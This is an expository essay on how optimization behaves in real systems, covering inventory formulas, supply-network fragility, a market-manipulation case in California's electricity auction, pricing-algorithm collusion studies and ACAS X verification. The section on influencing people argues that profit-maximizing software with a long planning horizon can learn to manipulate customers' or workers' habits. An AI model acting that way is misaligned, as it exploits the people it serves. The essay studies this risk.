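A factory can insure against late deliveries more easily than an airline can against missing crews, because it can keep spare parts on a shelf. In 1913 the engineer F. W. Harris published a formula for how many to buy at a time. If a factory uses $D$ parts a year, each order costs $K$ to place, and storing one part for a year costs $h$, the cheapest order size is

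$$Q=\sqrt{\frac{2KD}{h}}.$$

Suppose a car plant uses 100 sensors on each of 250 working days, and storing one costs $1 a year. If placing and shipping an order costs $500 regardless of its size, the plant minimizes its costs by ordering 5,000 sensors at a time, enough for 50 days. If electronic ordering and better transport cut the cost per order to $5, the best order size falls to 500 sensors, enough for five days. Average stock is half an order, so it drops from 25 days' use to two and a half. The larger stock would have kept the plant running through many short supply interruptions, even though nobody bought it as insurance.

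Planners then add safety stock for ordinary variation. A standard formula is

$$S=z\sqrt{L\sigma^2+d^2\sigma_L^2},$$

where $d$ is average daily use, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, $L$ is the average delivery time in days and $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of that time. The planner chooses $z$, and a value of 2 prevents a shortage in about 98% of order cycles. If daily use has a standard deviation of 20 and every delivery takes nine days, the plant needs 120 spare sensors, or just over one day's use.

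Now suppose that one delivery in 2,000 arrives 30 working days late. With weekly orders, this happens about once in 40 years. The formula then recommends 180 sensors, less than two days' use, because it averages the long delay over thousands of normal orders, so the delay adds only a little variability. The late delivery would still close the plant for weeks. One failure in 2,000 is also well within the 2% that the 98% target permits. The delay may not even be in the data used for the calculation, since ten years of weekly orders have a 78% chance of containing no such delay.

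### Lean production

Many companies came to hold little stock without using much mathematics. *Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz, 2023) describes just-in-time production as a management philosophy that aims to minimize the time between orders. It began at Toyota with kanban, a system in which each stage of production uses cards to request more parts from the previous stage. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *death to inventories long live inventories*, the lean movement of the 1980s and 1990s treated stock as a possible symptom of waste.

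An inventory model calculates a higher stock level when shortages become more expensive. A lean manager instead tries to remove the need for stock, for example by making small orders cheap, and the model will also calculate a lower stock level once it is given the new ordering cost. When a lean factory stops because it has run out of a part, the stoppage is evidence about running without slack, but it is little evidence about whether a solver searched too hard, because the factory may not have used one.

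Lean production has benefits. Ortiz studied about 2,500 publicly traded manufacturers between 1971 and 2019 and identified about 185 that adopted just-in-time. After adoption, their inventory fell by about 13% relative to sales, and their sales per worker rose by 7.5%. Adopters also had steadier sales than other firms. Ortiz doesn't treat these results as purely causal, since better-run firms may be more likely to adopt the practice. Keeping little inventory can also reveal faults. Even Brin, criticizing the practice in *The Bug in 'Just-in-Time' Economics*, accepts that Toyota found many inefficiencies once workers could no longer take replacements from a big pile.

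The same firms lost more sales when their suppliers were disrupted. Ortiz compared customers of the same supplier in years when severe weather struck the area around the supplier's headquarters. Sales fell about 8.6% more at just-in-time firms than at the others. A simpler version of the test gave a difference of only 2.5%, which could be chance, so the size of this effect is uncertain. In Ortiz's model of the economy, lean methods raise profits by 8.8% in normal times but more than double the fall in output during a severe supply disruption.

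### Time to recover and time to survive

A planner can use two measures to assess long interruptions without knowing how likely they are. A supplier's time-to-recover is how long it would take to return to full operation after a disruption. The time-to-survive is how long the rest of the system could keep running without loss during the disruption. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2015) describes software that Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues built for Ford, which uses both measures.

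The software closes one supplier site at a time for its time-to-recover, $t$, and uses a linear programme to find Ford's least costly response. In the simplest version, $y_{ij}$ is how much of product $j$ the working plant $i$ makes, and $l_j$ is the amount of lost sales:

$$\text{minimize }\sum_j f_jl_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i y_{ij}+l_j\ge d_jt-s_j,\quad \sum_j y_{ij}\le c_it,\quad y_{ij},l_j\ge0.$$

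Here $f_j$ is the profit on one unit, $d_j$ is weekly demand, $s_j$ is stock and $c_i$ is a plant's weekly capacity. The method resembles the N-1 test for power grids, except that it measures the damage from each failure and managers decide how to respond. It needs no probabilities at this stage because the damage usually depends on how long a site is closed, whatever the cause.

Of the 4,534 sites examined, 2,773 could close without affecting vehicle production, while closing any of 408 others would have a very large effect. Some of the largest exposures came from cheap parts, including a sensor that Ford's buyers had paid little attention to. More than 400 sites in Ford's existing monitoring programme posed almost no risk. The study also treats a very long time-to-survive as a possible sign of wasted stock. Five of its nine authors worked for Ford, and it reports the risks it found but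 not whether any stoppages were prevented. It assumes that Ford would respond perfectly, so real losses could be higher.

Suppose a supplier needs six weeks to recover and a factory has two weeks' stock of its part. An interruption costs the factory four weeks of output worth $10 million each, or $40 million. Holding four more weeks of stock costs $1 million a year, so it pays off if the yearly chance of an interruption, $p$, satisfies

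$$p\times\$40\text{ million}>\$1\text{ million},\quad\text{or}\quad p>2.5\%.$$

This assumes the factory loses the full value of the output. If it can avoid three-quarters of the loss by saving on materials or catching up later, the threshold rises to 10%.

Each extra week of stock adds the same cost and the same expected benefit, so the optimal plan jumps from two weeks to six when $p$ crosses 2.5%. With an estimate of 2.4%, an exact solver would return a plan with only two weeks, which saves an expected $40,000 a year compared with six. If the true chance is 5%, keeping two weeks instead of six costs an expected $1 million more a year. Past data can't show which figure is right, since ten years without an interruption are consistent with a yearly chance as high as 26%. The firm therefore has good reason to reject the plan that looks cheapest at its best estimate. It can still optimize fully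 by minimizing the worst expected cost over a plausible range, such as 1% to 5%, which gives six weeks.

### An earthquake and a lockdown

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan as a natural experiment. The four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, but their firms had suppliers and customers throughout the country. Using trading records for about half of Japan's firms, the study compared firms linked to the disaster area with firms further away in the supply network.

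| Link to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth the next year |
|---|---|
| Direct customer | 3.8 percentage points |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 points |
| Direct supplier | 3.1 points |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 points |

Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points, but would have reduced it by only 0.21 points if the disaster area had no trading links with the rest of the country. These figures rely on a model of the economy, so the comparisons between firms are stronger evidence. Those comparisons show that losses spread through supply networks, but not how far extra stock would have reduced them. A later simulation, *The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains*, uses settings calibrated to the earthquake and assumes firms aim to keep about nine days' supply of each input.

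The best evidence on stock comes from France in early 2020, when China's lockdown cut off some inputs a month or two before the pandemic disrupted production elsewhere. *Supply shocks in supply chains* (Martin, Lafrogne-Joussier and Mejean, 2021) compares nearly 15,000 French exporters that bought inputs from China with about 18,600 that bought them only from other countries. From February to June, the firms that bought from China lost 4.8% of their exports and 5.7% of their domestic sales relative to the others. The gap in exports reached 15% in April.

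Martin and colleagues then looked separately at the fifth of firms in each industry with the most stock. These firms' exports showed no significant fall, though their imports dropped much like other firms' did. One would expect this if stock protected their exports. But firms choose their own stock levels, and those that hold more may be better prepared in other ways. The stock figures were also from 2018 and didn't distinguish inputs from finished goods.

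Having suppliers in several countries gave no clear protection, partly because firms that had relied on China alone found new suppliers after the lockdown began. By June the gap between exposed firms and the rest had closed. This recovery and Toyota's in 1997 both support the view that firms can recover quickly without large reserves. A fire destroyed the factory that made almost all of Toyota's brake-pressure valves, and because Toyota kept little stock, it soon had to stop most of its Japanese production. Other suppliers improvised ways to make the valves, and Toyota was building cars again within about a week. It recovered quickly because, instead of stored parts, it could rely on other firms that had usable machines and were willing to help.

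### Shortages since 2021

Improvising is much harder when the missing part is a computer chip. Carmakers cut their chip orders when sales fell in spring 2020, and chipmakers sold the capacity to electronics firms. When car sales recovered, the carmakers had to wait for chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would reduce the industry's output by 7.7 million vehicles that year.

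Toyota, the company best known for just-in-time production, did better at first. After the 2011 earthquake, it had asked suppliers to hold two to six months of chips, which gave it a larger reserve than most of its rivals. But the shortage outlasted the reserve, and Toyota cut its planned worldwide production for September 2021 by 40%. Martin and colleagues note that stocks across French manufacturing were also historically low by then.

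In autumn 2025 a political dispute caused another chip shortage. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and the resulting stand-off with China blocked carmakers' supplies. On 29 October the European carmakers' association warned that factories running on dwindling reserves might stop within days (TTNews, 2025). Honda halted a Mexican plant (Chan and Chan, *A crisis at chipmaker Nexperia sent automakers scrambling. Here’s what to know*). These chips are cheap (CBT News, *Global auto production rattled as Nexperia chip shortage exposes supply-chain vulnerabilities*). This fits the Ford finding that what a company spends on a part is a poor guide to the damage that running out of it can do.

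Many companies have added stock since the Iran war disrupted trade in 2026. *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon* (Occhino, 2026) reports that 81% of supply-chain professionals in an August survey said their businesses were building reserves or were about to. The Swiss packaging maker SIG increased its inventory by about €80 million in six months, partly on purpose. These reports show that managers now value stock more, but they do not yet show that it has reduced their losses.

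Building stock during a shortage can make the shortage worse for others. A firm that adds four weeks of stock over eight weeks must order 50% more than it uses. When it later runs the stock down, its orders fall below its use. *Manufacturers Build October Buffers as Supply Shortages Stay Elevated* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a warning from the consultancy GEP that the reserves manufacturers were building could reduce later orders.

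### When every firm's best choice leaves the network fragile

Suppose the factory's four-week stoppage also costs its customers and their workers $60 million. If we count everyone's losses, the extra stock is worth buying when the yearly chance of an interruption is above 1%. The factory's own threshold is 2.5%. When the chance is between 1% and 2.5%, the factory's best plan is too fragile for everyone else, even if the factory knows the probability exactly and its solver works perfectly. Customers could pay for the extra stock or demand compensation for stoppages, but they often don't know where the risks are. During the Nexperia crisis, a Nissan executive told Autofile that carmakers find it harder to see the state of supply beyond their direct suppliers.

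Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, show how such gaps can add up. In their model, a firm needs $m$ different inputs and has $n$ possible suppliers for each. Each supply relationship works with probability $x$, and each supplier is itself able to produce with probability $r$. The firm can produce only if it gets every input from at least one supplier, which has probability

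$$\big(1-(1-xr)^n\big)^m.$$

Each supplier depends on its own suppliers in the same way, so the calculation repeats at each tier. Ford has up to ten tiers between itself and its raw materials. With ten tiers and two possible suppliers for each input, the formula gives these results.

| Chance that each relationship works | Firms able to produce if each needs one input | If each needs two inputs |
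|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 96.6% |
| 85% | 96.9% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 93.8% | 42% |
| 75% | 88.9% | 0.03% |

When products need two inputs, a drop from 95% to 85% stops about one firm in eight, and a further drop to 75% stops nearly all of them. Elliott and colleagues call this sudden fall a precipice, and it gets steeper as the number of tiers grows.

Firms can pay to make their supply relationships more reliable, for example with better contracts or by anticipating problems. Each firm spends only as much as its own profit justifies and ignores the benefit to firms further along the chain. Elliott and colleagues prove that, for a range of costs and profits, this leaves the network so fragile that a small shock to every relationship at once, such as tighter credit, could stop most production. A planner acting for everyone would never choose that position, because spending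 slightly more would bring a very large gain.

The proof shows that this can happen, but not how close any real network is to collapse. The model leaves out stocks of parts and the option of finding new suppliers after a failure, as many French importers did in 2020. Both would soften the collapse. But better optimization inside each firm wouldn't solve the problem in the model, since each firm is already making its best choice. The remedy has to change what firms pay for, through contracts, subsidies or a legal minimum like the N-1 rule.

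Governments can also hold the reserve themselves. China had built up record oil stocks before the Iran war, and Occhino reports that these stocks allowed it to cut imports from more than 11.5 million barrels a day to under 7 million by June 2026. The lower demand helped push the oil price below $70 in early July, which also benefited other buyers. Analysts warned that the price could rise towards $90 once China resumed heavy buying.

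## Electricity auctions and fuel pricing, where people respond to the optimizer

Companies that sell electricity change their behaviour in response to the software that schedules them, and they also supply much of its data. Each generator tells the market operator what it wants to be paid, and the dispatch solver treats these bids as costs. If a bid is misleading, the schedule with the lowest calculated cost may actually be expensive.

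### How the market pays a power station

California's grid operator, CAISO, runs one auction the day before delivery and another on the day of delivery. A power station's offer includes a charge for starting up, an hourly charge for running at its minimum output, and a price for each megawatt-hour above that minimum. The solver includes all three when calculating the cheapest schedule, but only the last one can set the market price.

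A station could therefore lose money by running when the operator needs it. CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011) explains that the operator prevents this with a make-whole payment, which covers any amount by which a station's bid costs exceed its market income. Suppose a station bids $5,000 an hour to run at its minimum of 100 MW, and the market price is $35 per megawatt-hour. It earns $3,500 an hour from the market and receives a make-whole payment of $1,500. Without these payments, stations would probably add their fixed costs to their energy prices, and the market price would no longer reflect the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour.

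The rules let a station register a minimum-output charge of up to twice its estimated cost. CAISO also wanted to avoid paying for power that a station never delivered, so it calculated the share of scheduled output above the minimum that the station had actually produced:

$$k=\frac{\text{metered output}-\text{minimum output}}{\text{day-ahead schedule}-\text{minimum output}}.$$

The formula mistakenly multiplied the station's day-ahead income by $k$ before subtracting it from the station's costs. If a station ran at its minimum, $k$ was zero, so the formula left out all of that income.

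### Bidding minus $30 to get paid more

In January 2010 a JPMorgan subsidiary took over the bidding for two gas-fired units at Huntington Beach in southern California. Their running costs were usually above the market price of electricity, and they lost money for eight months. In September the company began a new bidding strategy.

In CAISO's worked example, a power station can produce between 100 and 400 MW. Its owner registers a minimum-output charge of $10,000 an hour, twice the real cost, and bids −$30 per megawatt-hour for the other 300 MW, offering to pay the grid operator to take the power. This is the lowest bid the rules allow. The solver therefore calculates the cost of full output as only $10,000 − $9,000 = $1,000 an hour, or $2.50 per megawatt-hour. It schedules all 400 MW, and at a market price of $35 per megawatt-hour the station earns $14,000 an hour.

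On the day, the station offers up to $40 per megawatt-hour to buy back the 300 MW. The market price is still $35, so the station pays $10,500 and drops to its minimum output. In March 2011, CAISO changed the formula to count income from the full day-ahead schedule in such cases, which gives very different results for the same bids.

| One hour of operation | Original rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|
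| Registered minimum-output charge | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Day-ahead income counted against it | $0 | $14,000 |
| Deduction for buying back below the bid | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Make-whole payment | $8,500 | $0 |
| Market income after the buyback | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Actual running cost | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Profit | $7,000 | −$1,500 |

The deduction explains why JPMorgan's buyback bids were only slightly above the price it expected. A bid of $1,000 would have made the buyback more certain, but the deduction would have eliminated the make-whole payment.

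The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), its settlement with JPMorgan, reports that the two Huntington Beach units earned $21.9 million from the market from September 2010 to March 2011 and spent $29.5 million on gas and other operating costs. Make-whole payments of $34.6 million turned that loss into a $27 million profit before rent. CAISO estimated that the bidding practice accounted for about $57 million of make-whole payments over seven months, or 43% of the total. Electricity buyers in California and exporters bore the cost.

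The solver had found the cheapest schedule for the bids it received, and the schedule respected the grid's limits. A milder search would probably have chosen the station too, since its apparent cost was $2.50 when power was selling for $35. Choosing at random among good schedules might have helped a little by making the results harder to predict. FERC's staff found that JPMorgan could usually predict the results after testing how the market software responded.

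### New rules and new strategies

The first correction took effect on 26 March 2011, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2011). From April to June, JPMorgan used a different method. It bid −$30 for the last hours of one day, and the solver scheduled its stations at high output. The next day, JPMorgan bid $999 for the two hours after midnight. Large power stations can reduce their output only gradually, so the solver, which enforced that limit, had to schedule some of the expensive power after midnight. CAISO paid $999 per megawatt-hour when the market price was about $12.

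This strategy relied on a correct constraint and on the solver handling one day at a time. For a courier, planning each day separately means the software's objective doesn't reward influencing the next day. In the electricity market, it let a seller secure a commitment from the operator one day and set the price the next.

FERC investigated twelve JPMorgan bidding strategies in California and the Midwest, ten of which began while the investigation was under way. In one Midwest case, the company would have received about $2.5 million for running a plant on $123,000 of gas, but a human operator intervened. The bids prompted five urgent rule changes in 2011 and 2012. The bidders deliberately exploited the rules, and after the operator closed one gap, they found another.

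JPMorgan agreed in July 2013 to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. FERC's staff found that one Midwest strategy had broken a specific market rule by misstating how long a plant had to run, but most of the case rested on a general ban on market manipulation. In JD Supra's *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, lawyers point out that the California bids appeared consistent with the market's rules. FERC answered this kind of objection by saying that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive".

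CAISO later added broader protections, described in FERC's *Order Conditionally Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2013). One reduces payments to a station that departs from its instructions in at least four of the last twelve ten-minute periods. Another lets CAISO recover overpayments if a bidder uses the delivery formula to inflate them in an unforeseen way. Such rules handle inventive bidders better than another narrow constraint would, because they apply to tricks that nobody has described yet. But they work only after someone notices the trick, and CAISO's monthly make-whole payments had risen from their usual $5–11 million to $16 million in December 2010 before it began to investigate.

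### Petrol prices in Germany

CAISO's solver starts afresh with each auction, whereas pricing software for petrol stations keeps adjusting prices based on how customers and competitors reacted to earlier ones. German stations began to adopt this software widely in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to their margins.

No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the study looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. It tracked how often the price changed each day, how fast it followed competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather (Clark and Ershov 2023). For each of these four measures, a statistical test picked the week with the clearest break. The study counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of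 each other. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in summer 2017, when the software became widely available.

Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their margins, such as better management. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They found that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. (An AI safety report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), gives figures of 9% and 28%, which come from a 2020 draft.)

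An earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), gives more detail on markets with two stations. Margins didn't change when only one station adopted algorithmic pricing, but rose by 3.2 cents a litre when both did, starting about a year later. Stations in these markets became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

The comparison with monopolies is the strongest part of this evidence, because stations without competitors should also have gained if the software had simply predicted demand better. The main weakness is that the study inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, so a brand that changed its pricing policy in 2017 for some other reason could look like an adopter. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the brands or software companies.

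Faster repricing alone may explain part of the increase. Suppose two stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €1,400 a day until the other matches its price. Both then earn €700 for one day before prices recover. If matching takes a day, the station that undercuts gains €400 and then loses €300, so it comes out €100 ahead. If matching takes an hour, it gains only about €17 and then loses €300. Fast software can therefore make price cuts unprofitable without any agreement between the owners.

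### Do pricing algorithms learn to collude?

Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known simulation of this in 2020. Two sellers repeatedly choose among fifteen prices using Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. Each entry $Q(s,p)$ is the estimate for charging price $p$ after the two sellers charged the pair of prices $s$ in the previous round. When a seller earns profit $\pi$ and the market moves to $s'$, it updates the entry:

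$$Q(s,p)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p)+\alpha\Big[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q(s',p')\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. The sellers mostly choose the price with the highest estimated value, but at first they often try others at random. Nobody tells them to cooperate, and they can't communicate, but they still settle on prices well above the competitive level. When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this as a learned punishment that keeps prices up.

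*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the simulation with 1,024 pairs of sellers. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93, and the sellers averaged about 1.78, so the high prices are robust. The results gave much less support to the explanation that sellers keep prices high by punishing undercutting. Sellers also cut their prices after a forced price increase, which punishment for undercutting doesn't explain. In 914 pairs, play returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point. The standard test, a one-round price cut, was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible departure from the high price, which the sellers hadn't found, would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. When trained sellers were matched with sellers they hadn't trained with and learning was switched off, 80% of the increase over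 the competitive price disappeared.

Customers pay the same high price whether a threat of punishment or a learning error causes it. But a regulator's test that looks for punishment could miss high prices caused by a learning error.

A wrong model of demand can produce high prices even when the optimization is exact. Suppose each of two sellers has no costs and sells $100-2p+r$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $r$ is its competitor's. In competition, both charge 33.3. Now suppose that the two prices have always moved together and that each seller's software ignores the competitor. In the data, sales appear to follow $100-p$, so the software maximizes $p(100-p)$ and charges 50, the same price that two colluding sellers would choose. If one seller cut its price to 37.5 while the other stayed at 50, its profit would rise from 2,500 to about 2,810, but it can't learn this from data in which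 the prices always moved together.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) identifies conditions under which errors of this kind raise prices, even if the sellers' software isn't exactly synchronized. Better information can remove the problem. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports a comparison in which prices became competitive when the sellers' software learned what every possible price would have earned, but stayed high when it estimated this with a faulty model.

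Two further results cast doubt on how well the simulations describe real markets. Calvano's simulated sellers needed about a million rounds to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German petrol prices changed about once an hour in the data Assad and colleagues used, so the same learning would take more than a century. If the commercial software learned to keep prices high within a year or two, it must work differently. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment in which people could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm, found only limited evidence that the algorithm helped them collude. Participants often overrode it or undercut its prices.

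### Law and research in 2026

Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between competitors. Clark and Ershov explain that a company generally doesn't break such laws by adopting pricing software on its own, even if prices rise. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues that looking for overt communication misses how learning algorithms coordinate, since they exchange information through the market. It also warns against banning all such exchange, because learning depends on it. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts pricing algorithms that several competitors share, so it doesn't cover the independent learners in the simulations.

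Since 1 April 2026, German petrol stations have been able to raise prices only at noon, though they can lower them at any time. The rule was meant to make prices easier to follow. According to the German Federal Government's *Fuel tax and petrol station regulations*, prices had previously changed up to 22 times a day on average, and stations that break the rule face fines of up to €100,000. *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation*, a study by the German economic research institute ZEW, found that retail margins rose by 6 cents a litre after the rule took effect. A station that can't raise its price again until tomorrow has a reason to set today's noon price high. The study covers only 14 days during a fuel crisis, so the long-term effect may differ, but it suggests that sellers adapt to constraints too.

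Researchers broadly agree that simple learning algorithms can produce high prices in simulations, but they disagree about why. Field evidence from outside petrol is growing. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on language models that set prices, cites studies of online sellers in which faster pricing technology raised prices even at sellers that lacked it.

### When influencing people becomes the best policy

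A courier's routing system trained to maximize a year's profit could gain by influencing drivers and dispatchers. To put this in general terms, let $h_t$ describe people's habits on day $t$, $a_t$ the system's action and $r$ its reward. A system that plans over $T$ days solves

$$\text{maximize }\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,h_t)\quad\text{where}\quad h_{t+1}=f(h_t,a_t).$$

If $T=1$, the habits are fixed and the system can only respond to them. If $T$ is larger, an action can be worth taking for its effect on $h$, even if it earns less today.

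For example, suppose a petrol station earns €1,000 a day with steady prices. If it changes its prices constantly, some drivers go elsewhere and it earns €900 a day for the first 30 days. After that, drivers have given up comparing prices, and the station earns €1,200 a day. Steady prices earn more over any period shorter than 45 days, but over a year constant changes earn €429,000 against €365,000. A profit target and a long enough planning period are therefore enough to make pricing software choose constant changes, even if it has no goal of confusing drivers. None of the German studies shows that stations changed their prices for this reason, but *Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) reports that frequent changes made it harder for drivers to decide when to refuel.

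A one-shot schedule isn't rewarded for changing people's habits, but a system that keeps adjusting can learn which actions make people easier to profit from. Limiting its planning period to one day reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In simulations published in 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed that a learner rewarded only for immediate results can still come to influence its future conditions if an outer training process keeps the versions that do best over time. A company runs a similar process when it compares several pricing programs and keeps the one with the highest yearly profit.

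### Shifts that suit the model but not the staff

Staff scheduling software usually produces a one-shot plan, but it can still harm people. A typical program forecasts how many customers a shop will have each hour and finds the cheapest set of shifts to serve them. If the forecast changes, a new schedule may save an hour's wages by moving someone's shift at short notice. The worker may then have to find childcare or miss a second job, and the model includes neither.

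Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and colleagues tested more stable schedules in a randomized experiment at 28 shops of the US clothing chain Gap. Managers gave staff more consistent start times and more predictable hours, and let them swap shifts through an app. Sales rose by 7% and sales per hour of work by 5%, and workers reported sleeping better. The old schedules had therefore been costing Gap money as well as harming its staff. Much of the instability came from head office changing deliveries and promotions at short notice, so software wasn't the only cause.

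Once Gap had measured the problem, it had a financial reason to fix it. Where stable shifts cost an employer more than they bring in, workers need a contract or a law to protect them. Several US cities, including Seattle and New York, require large retailers or fast-food chains to give about two weeks' notice of shifts, and many of these laws require extra pay for late changes. An employer can add that payment to its scheduling model, where a late change would otherwise cost nothing.

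## Collision avoidance and data-centre cooling

Like petrol-pricing software, ACAS X and Google's data-centre cooling system are optimized controllers that act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation they face next. ACAS X advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft, and Google's system adjusts cooling equipment. JPMorgan profited from misleading California's electricity auction, but nobody profits from misleading either of these systems. Their difficulties come mostly from physics, faulty sensors and pilots who don't behave as modelled.

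### How ACAS X computes its advice

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which follows hand-written rules that assume pilots obey its advice. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the TCAS advice, and the rules didn't let TCAS reverse its advice to the other pilot. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes ACAS X, the successor that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing. ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of scores, which a computer works out in advance by dynamic programming.

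This method divides the possible situations into a grid and works backwards from the moment when the aircraft would pass each other. Let $V_k(s)$ be the lowest expected cost from situation $s$ with $k$ steps left, $c(a)$ the cost of advisory $a$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ the chance that it leads to situation $s'$. Then

$$V_k(s)=\min_a\Big[c(a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s')\Big].$$

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 20 for each step under an advisory. The grid divides height into boxes, and the aircraft collide if they end in the same box. Without an advisory, an aircraft stays in its box 80% of the time, drifts up one box 10% of the time, and drifts down one box 10% of the time. Under a climb advisory, it rises one box 80% of the time, rises two boxes 10% of the time, and stays in its box 10% of the time.

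| Height above the other aircraft | One step left: no advisory | One step left: climb | Two steps left: no advisory | Two steps left: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same box | 800 | 120 | 100 | 48 |
| One box | 100 | 20 | 28 | 22 |
| Two boxes | 0 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

With two steps left, climbing from the same box carries a penalty of 20 for the advisory, plus 80% of 20 and 10% of 120, for a total of 48. Two boxes up, waiting has the lower penalty. The real calculation may involve ten million situations and more possible paths than there are particles in the universe, but it takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The result is exactly optimal for the grid, penalties and probabilities used.

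This calculation weighs the risk of collision against the penalty for advisories instead of setting a limit on that risk. If the penalty for each step under an advisory were 150 instead of 20, the choice with the lowest expected penalty one box up with one step left would be to issue no advisory and accept a 10% chance of collision. The designers have a good reason to penalise advisories, because needless ones disrupt pilots and can make them distrust the system. But depending on the penalties chosen, an optimal table can still give advice that a safety engineer would reject.

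ACAS X has a very small action space. Apart from "clear of conflict" and a special instruction to level off when several aircraft are nearby, it can issue only sixteen advisories:

- Do not climb, or do not descend, faster than 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet a minute (eight advisories).
- Maintain at least the current rate of climb or descent (two).
- Climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute or more (two).
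- Strengthen an earlier climb or descent to at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet a minute (four).

It never asks for a turn. The system updates its estimate of both aircraft's positions once a second and consults the table again.

In simulated encounters, ACAS X cut the risk of a near-collision by 47% compared with TCAS, while giving 40% fewer alerts. But on approaches to parallel runways, it gave 2,783 more alerts than TCAS. The designers hadn't modelled those approaches separately, so the optimization didn't account for aircraft usually being safe when they fly close together there.

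### Comparing the table with a proof

A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University checked the table against an independent model of how aircraft move. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, meaning the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory always prevents a near-collision.

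For a climb advisory, let $h_n(t)$ be the lowest height the pilot could reach after $t$ seconds while still complying. If the other aircraft starts at distance $r$ and relative height $h$, and the two close at speed $v$, the advisory is safe when, at every future time,

$$|r-vt|>500\quad\text{or}\quad h<h_n(t)-100.$$

The pilot may climb faster than the advisory requires, but that only adds separation from an aircraft below. The team proved the result with KeYmaera X, which checks proofs about systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Because the proof covers every future path, checking a row of the ACAS X table requires only arithmetic on the current situation.

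*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) compared the advice at 648,591,384,375 grid points with these regions. If pilots took three seconds to react, the table's advice failed the safety condition at 2.3% of the points even though another advisory would have passed. The other 97.7% includes points where no advisory passed, so it isn't a measure of safety. Both percentages count every grid point equally, however rarely aircraft get into that situation.

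In one counterexample, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, and the gap closes at 180 feet a second. One aircraft is climbing at 50 feet a second and the other is descending at the same speed. If neither pilot does anything, they pass each other's height after 12 seconds and are more than 1,000 feet apart vertically when their paths cross at 22 seconds. ACAS X says "do not climb". The pilot levels off after rising another 155 feet, by which time the descending aircraft is heading for almost the same height. When their paths cross, the vertical gap is

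$$1{,}200-1{,}111-155=-66\text{ feet},$$

which is a near-collision that the advice itself has caused. The main cause was the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet. The developers began improving the timing estimate, and their own simulations had independently revealed similar behaviour.

Many of the billions of counterexamples were false alarms, because ACAS X would have corrected its advice a few seconds later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore also accepted any advisory that a later one could still correct. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples (at most 0.14% of the points), depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot reacted. The researchers gave the ACAS X developers test encounters based on these cases. Even the remaining counterexamples may be safe, since the conditions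 are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

### Assumptions about pilots and other aircraft

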